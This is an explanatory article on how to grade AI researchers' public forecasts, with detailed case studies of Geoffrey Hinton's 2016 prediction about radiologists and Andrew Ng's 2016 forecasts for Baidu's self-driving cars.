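# How public predictions by leading deep learning researchers have turned out

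## What counts as a checkable prediction, and how to grade one

Since about 2012, researchers in deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, have publicly predicted what AI would do and by when. Their record is mixed. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Nearly ten years later, the economist Joshua Gans, who had been in the audience, found radiologists "thriving". Christian Szegedy, then at Google, expected computers to surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Colleagues took this for a joke, but the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, thinks the date "now appears to have been conservative".

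Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. To train the network, researchers give it many examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates those shifts, came into wide use in the mid-1980s. Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, dates the return of deep networks to 2012, when Hinton and his students beat the best computer vision methods of the day. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are also networks of this general kind. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, and usually train them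 further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Here, a leading researcher is someone who made their name through technical work on deep learning systems. This includes people who now run companies, such as Dario Amodei, who did research at Google and OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic. It excludes investors, journalists and executives with no research background. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published dated forecasts, is included only for comparison. A chief executive's commercial interest may help explain an error, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction came true.

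### The parts of a checkable prediction

A checkable prediction is a public statement with an event, a deadline and a threshold clear enough that outsiders could agree whether it came true. Graders also need the speaker's confidence to judge how wrong the speaker was, though not to decide whether the event happened. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed) invites its staff to make predictions on a form with blanks for the confidence, the event and the date. The form has no blank for the threshold, so staff have to include it in the wording of the event.

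Two forecasts from a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, show how much depends on that wording. Simon said that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". He also said that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes both in a review of past AI forecasts that he wrote for Open Philanthropy. The chess forecast has its threshold built in, because the chess world already has a way of deciding who is champion. A computer beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. (Even here a stickler could object that winning a match against the champion is not the same as holding the title.)

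The music forecast is much harder to check because Simon didn't specify which critics would judge the piece, how many there would be, or whether they would know that a machine had written it. A checkable version might read, "I am 80% confident that by the end of 1967 at least six out of ten professional critics, listening without knowing the composer, will call a computer's composition worth performing in public." But every number in that sentence except the year is invented. The forecaster has to set the thresholds beforehand, because a grader who fills in a missing one afterwards is grading a prediction that nobody made.

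Careful forecasters also set thresholds that turn out to be ambiguous. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Five months before the deadline the prediction seemed plainly to have failed, but on a closer look the case was "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed". Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems, partly avoid this problem because it is clear whether a score has passed a stated threshold, such as 90%. People can still disagree about whether a high score shows the ability that the speaker had in mind.

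The predicted event also has to come from the speaker's own words, because retellings change it. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that machines would surpass humans "in general reasoning" in the next decade. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) reports his view that computers will beat people at "finding and proving new theorems by 2030". Yang-Hui He's later account mentions only proving. Finding a theorem worth proving is a different skill from proving it, so a grader could reasonably pass one version and fail another.

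Predictions also differ in what they are about, and so in what evidence would settle them. Take the translation of contracts from German into English:

- A capability prediction is a claim about what an AI system will be able to do in a test or demonstration. By a given year, a program will translate contracts with no more errors than a professional makes.
- A deployment prediction is a claim about how widely people will use such a system in ordinary life or business. By that year, most large law firms will have the program do the first draft.
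- A displacement prediction is a claim that AI will reduce the number of people employed in some work. By that year, fewer people will earn their living by translating contracts.

A blind test would settle the capability claim, a survey of law firms would settle the deployment claim, and employment figures would settle the displacement claim, though employment could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Each claim can be true without the next one being true. Firms may hold back from using a good program because of liability or habit, and cheap translation may bring in so much new business that the number of translators rises. Of the three, researchers know most about capability. Gans makes this point about Hinton, who had the expertise to judge whether software could take over the diagnostic task but not much of what bears on whether to train radiologists.

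### Grades and scores

Each prediction gets one of five grades, according to how things stood in December 2026.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The event happened, at the stated threshold, on or before the deadline. |
| Met late | The event happened, but after the deadline. |
| Missed | The deadline has passed and the event has still not happened. |
| Not yet due | The deadline is still ahead and the event has not happened. |
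| Cannot be graded | The event, deadline or threshold is too unclear, or nobody has the evidence that would settle the matter. |

"Met late" covers both a six-month delay and Simon's thirty-year one, so the grade should include the length of the delay. A claim that something will not happen by a certain date is missed if the event occurs before then, and met only once the date has passed without it. A claim that AI will never do something can be graded as missed but never as met, because it has no deadline.

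A prediction that cannot be graded may still be right. Dan Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, but he thought Naisbitt's broad picture of the future was better than most of the others'.

A prediction is too early if the event happened after the predicted date, and too late if the event happened before it. A prediction can therefore be met and still be too late. This is a minor error if the speaker said "by 2030", which allows for any earlier year, and a more serious one if the speaker named 2030 as the most likely date.

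Where a forecaster states a probability, a finer measure is available. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or do not, the version in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* is the simplest:

$$B = \frac{(f_1 - x_1)^2 + (f_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (f_N - x_N)^2}{N}$$

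Here *B* is the Brier score, *N* is the number of predictions, *f* is the stated probability of each event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, which doubles the figures for a yes-or-no question.)

A forecaster who gives 95% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.95² = 0.9025, and one who gives it 60% scores 0.60² = 0.36. If the event does happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the bolder forecaster does about 0.16 better than the cautious one if the event happens and about 0.54 worse if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

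The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*. The expected score is then

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$

and it is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Any other answer adds exactly (*f* − *p*)² to the expected score. For an event with a real chance of 60%, a forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.24, and one who says 95% can expect 0.3625. Exaggerated certainty does not pay, then, even when the event is more likely than not. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

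A score also needs something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the real forecaster scored about 0.095. Weather services know how often it rains, but there is no such record for first-time events such as a machine outdoing mathematicians. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to judge old forecasts that looked ten years ahead or more, and had no baseline for most of them. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, the information needed to check the others was often hard to find, and forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence.

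Hinton did not give a probability either. As quoted in The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. People can attach different probabilities to a phrase like that. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase with him, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He later drew up a table that put "almost certain" at about 93%, give or take six points. People agree more closely on strong words than on middling ones, but still not completely. In a CIA survey, the most common reading of "undoubtedly" was 100% among analysts and 90% among policy officers.

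"Completely obvious" probably belongs in that range. If the event failed to happen, the penalty would be 0.81 for a 90% forecast and the maximum of 1 for a 100% forecast. But Hinton also said "It might be 10 years", and perhaps he meant that only the outcome was obvious, not the date. If he privately put 60% on the five-year date, the penalty would be 0.36. Each of these penalties depends on an assumption about what he meant.

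### Which predictions people remember

There is no complete list of deep learning researchers' predictions, and people tend to repeat the spectacular mistakes. The Decoder mentions that the video of Hinton's remark has circulated widely. Far fewer people remember that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues give the details in a footnote to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) and suggest that the forecast worked because a chess rating is a far more specific target than "machine intelligence".

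A record limited to predictions whose deadlines have passed is biased toward those that expected events too early. Suppose someone compiles such a record in December 2026. It would include a failed forecast for 2021 but not a forecast for 2030, even if the predicted event happened in 2026. Because many forecasts that put events too late would be missing, a reader would conclude that researchers always expect too much too soon. Adding only the events that came ahead of schedule would create the opposite bias, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be met before then but cannot yet be missed. The record therefore also needs to include the forecasts still waiting for their event, graded "not yet due".

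People usually cite the forecasts of the 1950s to 1970s as evidence that AI researchers promise too much. Muehlhauser read the originals in context and found real optimism. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", and the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. But some of the most famous quotations are less sweeping or less certain than people suppose. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently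 denied having said it. Many computer scientists were also less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and America, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers often exaggerate it, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the 65 published forecasts that earlier researchers had collected, because about 70% came from three groups of people and most had been chosen because they were easy to find.

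The cases that follow are public statements by researchers with a technical reputation, on subjects from medicine and cars to mathematics and office work. They include successes, failures and predictions whose deadlines are still ahead. Most name an outcome that outsiders can check and a deadline for it. A few are too vague to grade but are included because they have been influential. The set is hand-picked, so the share of correct predictions in it is not an estimate of how often deep learning researchers are right. Surveys come closer to that, because many researchers answer the same question before anyone knows the outcome.

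## Hinton on radiologists, 2016

Hinton made his remark at a 2016 conference in Toronto, which the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Many retellings give his five-year deadline but omit what he said next: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The longer, ten-year deadline has only just passed. A reader who discussed the quotation on a forum page, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, put it at November 2026.

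Nobody on stage objected. Gans, who recalls finding the argument compelling, says Hinton was sitting with Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other prominent AI researchers. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he hadn't thought of the remark as a public statement, "just a lecture at a hospital". He probably made it more than once. A post on the radiology site AuntMinnie reproduces a magazine interview in which he repeats the prediction and adds that he had said this at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well".

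Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, but grading the remark requires dividing it further. The claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" is a prediction about capability. Gans takes Hinton to have meant something stronger, that AI would diagnose without human involvement, and Hinton now sums up the remark as a forecast that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This stronger version is a prediction about deployment. The advice implies a third prediction, about displacement, because it makes sense only if the existing radiologists were going to be enough.

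| Claim | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning will read scans better than radiologists | Met late for abdominal CT scans in a test, about five years after the first date and just inside the second. Not shown for scans in general. |
| Radiologists will no longer read scans | Missed |
| There will be no need to train more radiologists | Missed |

### How well software reads scans

The best-known early evidence for Hinton's prediction came a year later from a Stanford group that included the AI researcher Andrew Ng. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had already labelled each image with up to 14 conditions by searching its accompanying report. The group trained a 121-layer network on most of the collection to estimate the probability of pneumonia, and kept 420 images for the test. Four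 Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled those images without seeing the patients' histories.

*CheXNet* scores each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and the network against votes of three radiologists too. The network gives a probability of pneumonia, so its users can choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more of the sick (higher sensitivity) but clears fewer of the healthy (lower specificity). All four radiologists fell below the curve of the network's results at different cut-offs, so for each of them there was a cut-off at which the network did at least as well on both measures. A later version of the paper repeats the comparison with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

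This was an impressive result on a narrow question. The network was scored against other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, so the result showed that it could predict those readings, not that it could tell who had an infection. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms, history and tests as well as the X-ray. According to Practical Patient Care, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner thought the paper was carefully worded to claim only detection of pneumonia on X-rays, but that Ng should have known better than to call it diagnosis in a tweet. The university's announcement was headlined *Algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists*. Critics also attacked the training labels. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?* points out that "pneumonia", "consolidation" and "infiltration" were separate labels in the data, whereas radiologists consider pneumonia one kind of consolidation.

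A more serious problem was that such networks could be less accurate at other hospitals. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. In three of five such comparisons, accuracy was significantly lower at the outside hospital.

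The networks did worse in Indiana partly because they used a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH ones, so guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image and none of the NIH ones would score 0.861 on the combined set. Networks could do this because they identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of the images from those two sources. When Zech and colleagues built a training set with equal rates of pneumonia from both places, the drop in Indiana disappeared.

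Radiologists' scores also depend on the choice of images. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) reports that the same radiologists caught about 79% of collapsed lungs in one set of X-rays and 52% in another. A claim that software beats radiologists therefore means little unless both have read the same scans, preferably from a hospital whose scans weren't used to train the software.

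Even then, software that does well in tests may not help patients. Deena Mousa, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes an earlier example in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In 1998, American regulators approved software that helps doctors read mammograms (breast X-rays), after trials in which doctors using it did better than doctors alone. By 2010, clinicians were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

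That history is a good reason to give weight to MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of modern software in ordinary breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, more than 105,000 women at four sites had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to look at. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

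Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That is 29% more, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. It was still unclear whether the extra cancers mattered. If they did, fewer women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. The final count, in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), was 82 of these "interval cancers" among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other.

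The press release called this a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the ratio between the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could be anywhere from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) quotes them acknowledging that the trial was not large enough to show that AI-supported screening was better.

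MASAI is strong evidence that AI can safely reduce radiologists' work, at least in Swedish screening with one brand of software. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial gives little support to Hinton's claim. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing it. According to the same ten-year review, AI combined with one radiologist detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04), and so did AI alone (0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04). These results cover only the detection of cancer in mammograms.

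Until 2026, nearly all radiology software was built to answer a single question, though most scans a radiologist reads raise more than one. In March, NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) described Merlin, a general model for abdominal CT scans that outperformed specialised tools at the tasks they were built for. (A CT scan combines many X-rays into a stack of cross-sections.) On 18 September, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published DAMO RADAR in *Science*.

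RADAR is an AI model that checks scans for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) describes it in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The researchers trained the model on scans paired with radiologists' reports on them, rather than having doctors outline every tumour by hand. The model picks out each organ and connects it with the part of the report that describes it, so that healthy tissue elsewhere interferes less. Its average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations from ordinary practice.

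The researchers also had 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. On average, RADAR performed better than 23 of them and slightly worse than the other three, who were senior radiologists. When radiologists worked with the model, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each case.

That comparison is the main reason for grading the capability prediction as met late. Eleven of the 26 readers were senior, so RADAR was not compared only with beginners, and abdominal CT scans are among the harder scans to read. But the radiologists lacked the patient histories and laboratory results they would ordinarily have, and 300 patients make a small sample for 146 conditions. RADAR also does not cover brains, bones or ultrasound. Hinton never specified which scans he meant, so a stricter grader could take "better than radiologists" to mean all the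 scans that radiologists read, and grade the prediction as missed. DAMO Academy has released the model's code and weights, so other hospitals can now check whether it has the problem that Zech and colleagues found.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The displacement prediction is much easier to grade. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, interviewed. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. (Mousa has $520,000 for 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. The 9% rise suggests that her figure is really for the year before.)

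Hospitals are also training more radiologists. In 2025, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology residency places (hospital training after medical school), 4% more than in 2024. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, has gone from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (November 2026) that radiologists were still in demand and that hospitals were also short of the technologists who operate the scanners, by about 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

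Hinton's advice was wrong even with his hedge that it might take ten years, because the hedge relied on his false claim that there were "plenty of radiologists already". If hospitals had stopped taking radiology residents in 2016 and started again five years later, when his first deadline had passed, the country would now have several thousand fewer radiologists, assuming an intake near today's, on top of its present shortage.

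The advice was more defensible for someone just leaving college. An American radiologist needs four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two years of further specialisation, according to The New Republic. A student who started in 2016 would therefore qualify in 2026 or 2027, so the later of Hinton's dates was the relevant one. Even so, that student would now be entering a profession with thousands of openings.

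### Why better software did not mean fewer radiologists

Mousa's analysis, which Gans largely endorses, explains how software could do so well in tests while hospitals kept hiring. American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most detect a single finding in a single type of image. One might check a chest CT for lung nodules and another for broken ribs. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know what to ask each one. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total, though these conditions account for only a minority of scans. RADAR weakens this part of the explanation as it applies to abdominal scans, but it arrived far too late to affect the previous decade's hiring.

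Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In 2012, researchers followed radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and patients, teaching, and doing similar work. If software cut that reading time by 44%, as in MASAI, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's week. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so a few years of such growth would offset that saving.

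The 36% figure may be too low for radiologists as a whole. A commenter on Mousa's article points out that the study covered only hospital staff, and that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Hinton told Big Technology that his idea of the work in 2016 came from one such person, a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job where he only interpreted scans.

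Rules also limit what software can do without a doctor. For software that assists a doctor, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks the maker to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Software that works alone must meet a much higher standard, which includes recognising and refusing scans it can't handle. One of the few products allowed to work alone, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with that damage, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor. A developer who retrains an approved model needs approval again, so what hospitals can buy lags behind what researchers can build. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

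Malpractice insurers are wary because a fault in a program could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, while a careless radiologist harms one at a time. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would have to carry the risk itself or persuade the vendor to do so, as the maker of IDx-DR has agreed to do for uses covered by the product's licence.

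Finally, when scans become quicker or cheaper, doctors order more of them, which economists call elastic demand. Mousa's example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Yet no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 after the switch, and doctors could use scans for decisions that could not have waited for the slower reports.

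Hinton now puts elastic demand first among the reasons he was wrong. It is a good reason to doubt that AI will cut radiologists' jobs in future, but it probably explains less of the past decade than the rules and the narrowness of the software. Radiologists kept their jobs mainly because hospitals never handed the reading of scans over to AI. Demand can absorb a lot of saved time only if AI saves that much. Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of radiologists were using any AI in 2024, and in a 2025 survey just 19% of those who had begun to use it reported a high degree of success. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that demand was rising anyway because Americans were getting older and more of them had health insurance.

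### Hinton's corrections, and the case that he was only early

Hinton has revised the prediction several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as a clarification that he had meant only image analysis. If so, he was reading his original remark generously, since he had said that people should stop training radiologists. He stood by the general direction of his prediction, and said that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

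Two months later, in an interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records, he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", though he didn't mean exactly three, and partly blamed the conservatism of the medical professions. Tripling his original five years would move the date to 2031. By June 2026 he was calling it "a bad prediction" and himself "way early". He still expected AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases and otherwise busy with the rest of their work, but he gave no date by which to judge this prediction. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

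If RADAR's results hold up elsewhere, Hinton overcorrected in 2023. Software matched most radiologists on abdominal CT about seven years before the earliest date he gave that year, and just within the ten years he had allowed in 2016. He had underestimated how long hospitals would take to change. When they didn't change, he seems to have become too pessimistic about the software.

Some hospital leaders think the technology is already good enough. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, said in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Leaders who take this view cite lower costs and the results in breast screening, and say that regulation is the obstacle. If they are correct, Hinton was roughly right about what AI could do but wrong about law and institutions.

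Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist, answers Katz in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. He argues that finding an abnormality is only the start, because someone has to decide what it means for a patient with a particular history and earlier scans. Removing the radiologist also leaves it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, since vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. And the savings would be small, because radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of a hospital's operating costs. Seth doesn't think that the job is safe from automation for ever. He considers it "highly likely" that AI will eventually be able to interpret scans alone. (Both men have an interest in the matter. Katz's hospitals pay radiologists, and Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to them.)

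For breast screening, Katz has a reasonable case, given the ScreenTrustCAD result. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But they follow the MASAI model, in which a radiologist still reads every image, and Jessie Gommers, first author on the final MASAI results, says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". "A great deal of radiologists" would have to include people who read much more than mammograms, and nobody has run a comparable trial for most of that work.

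"Early, not wrong" is a fair description of Hinton's claim about reading scans, but it doesn't excuse his advice, which was about what to do in 2016 and so depended on the timing being right.

### Whether the remark put students off

Hinton's critics sometimes also accuse him of helping to cause the shortage by scaring students away. A radiology resident who was in college in 2016 wrote in The New Republic about knowing "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about the same effect today. These reports are believable but anecdotal, and in the late 2010s Hinton was far from the only person predicting the end of radiology.

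The record number of residency places doesn't settle the question, because it measures how many residents hospitals want, not how many students apply. Better evidence would be the number of applicants per place before and after 2016, compared with other specialties, and surveys that asked students for their reasons. Reincke describes radiology as one of the most competitive fields in American medicine. If programmes filled their places anyway, discouraging some students would have changed who became radiologists but not how many did. It is therefore hard, on present evidence, to blame Hinton for much of the shortage.

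Radiologists are now more concerned with how to train people alongside software that can do much of the reading. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, fears that trainees who rely on AI from the start will never learn to notice its mistakes. There is older evidence that software can mislead even specialists. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image themselves before seeing the software's answer.

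## Ng on self-driving cars, 2016

Unlike Hinton, who was predicting what other people would build, Andrew Ng made his best-known forecast about his own employer's product. In 2016 he was chief scientist at Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine and was developing self-driving cars. That March, in the strategy+business interview *An Advocate of Deep Learning*, the interviewer asked him whether such cars were feasible any time soon. Ng said yes. He hoped that Baidu would "commercialize self-driving cars in about three years" and mass-produce them in five. He added that the dates were difficult to predict, "but this is our best guess right now."

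His deadlines were therefore about March 2019 and March 2021. Both are deployment predictions, because commercialising a car means selling it or rides in it, rather than showing that it can drive. "Hope" and "best guess" suggest that Ng wasn't very sure. The plan also depended on quick approval from regulators.

### Buses first, and beacons for construction workers

In an earlier interview, which Driverless Future summarises, Ng said that Baidu would start with buses on fixed routes or in small areas, and that large numbers of them would be running within three years. Baidu could choose well-kept routes without unmapped construction sites, so the buses would avoid most "corner cases", strange events that happen once in every 10,000 or 100,000 miles of driving. Ng thought machine learning could not prepare a vehicle for these. He told The Wall Street Journal that shuttles driving a small loop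 would appear in China by the end of 2018. According to Gardner Web's *China's Baidu to Test Driverless Cars in U.S*, he said that Baidu's vehicle might eventually drive like a person, but "not in two years".

On ordinary roads, Ng wanted to change the surroundings as well as the car. For example, he didn't think computer vision would reliably distinguish a construction worker's signals to stop and go in the near term, so he suggested giving the worker a wireless beacon. In July he told Fortune (2016) that cities would need infrastructure that could communicate with the cars. Asked about turning people's own cars into taxis while the owners weren't using them, he said "a couple years would be a very aggressive timeline".

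Driverless Future objected that corner cases can happen even on a perfectly mapped route, because pedestrians walk into closed areas, oil spills and roads flood. That is true, but a fixed route makes them rarer. The transport engineer Steven Shladover, quoted in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?*, argued that limiting the situations a vehicle must handle makes automation far more feasible. Later events mostly support Ng and Shladover. The driverless services that succeeded all keep to areas that the company has chosen and mapped, though they are taxis rather than buses.

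The dates came from Baidu as well as Ng. In December 2015 the company promised self-driving buses within three years and mass production within five, according to Digital Trends' *Self-driving buses are next on the docket for Baidu*. The following June Wang Jing, a senior vice president, said mass production was five years away, according to Korosec (2016), *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021*. In September the chief financial officer repeated both the three-year and five-year figures, so the predicted wait was as long as it had been nine months earlier. Cendrowski (2016), in *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon*, considered the schedule among the most ambitious in the industry, on a par with Elon Musk's for Tesla, and doubted that Chinese regulators would move fast enough.

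By October 2017 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was promising a self-driving bus on a set route for 2018 and fully autonomous cars for 2021, according to Fox Business' *Baidu Plans Fully Self-Driving Bus in China Next Year*. Five months later he said such cars might need another three to five years to reach highways and city streets, which China Daily reported as good news in *Self-driving cars may appear sooner than expected* (2018). The new forecast moved the date to between 2021 and 2023.

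### Grades for 2019, 2021 and 2026

| Ng's prediction for Baidu | At the deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial self-driving cars by about March 2019 | Missed | Met late, by nearly three and a half years |
| Mass production by about March 2021 | Missed | Missed |

Baidu came closest to meeting the first deadline with its buses. In July 2018 it announced that it had made its hundredth small self-driving bus with the manufacturer King Long. Baidu had planned for public roads, but the buses ran mainly in parks and other closed sites, usually with an attendant on board. It was not yet selling driverless cars or rides in them.

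Baidu launched the Chinese brand of its taxi service, Luobo Kuaipao (Apollo Go in English), in August 2021, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That was five months after the deadline for mass production. At the end of the year it had a little over 400 robotaxis, by the count in EqualOcean's *Corner Cases Analysis and Its Solutions in China's Automated Driving Industry*. This was the largest fleet of the three main Chinese operators, but a pilot by car industry standards.

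Baidu (2025) announced that its Apollo Go taxis in mainland China no longer carried staff, and China Daily reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports from the company's results that by October 2026 the service had a presence in 30 cities and its vehicles had driven more than 390 million kilometres. The 30 include cities such as London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is still testing. FintecDaily's figures to mid-2026 show that about two-thirds of the distance driven by then was fully driverless.

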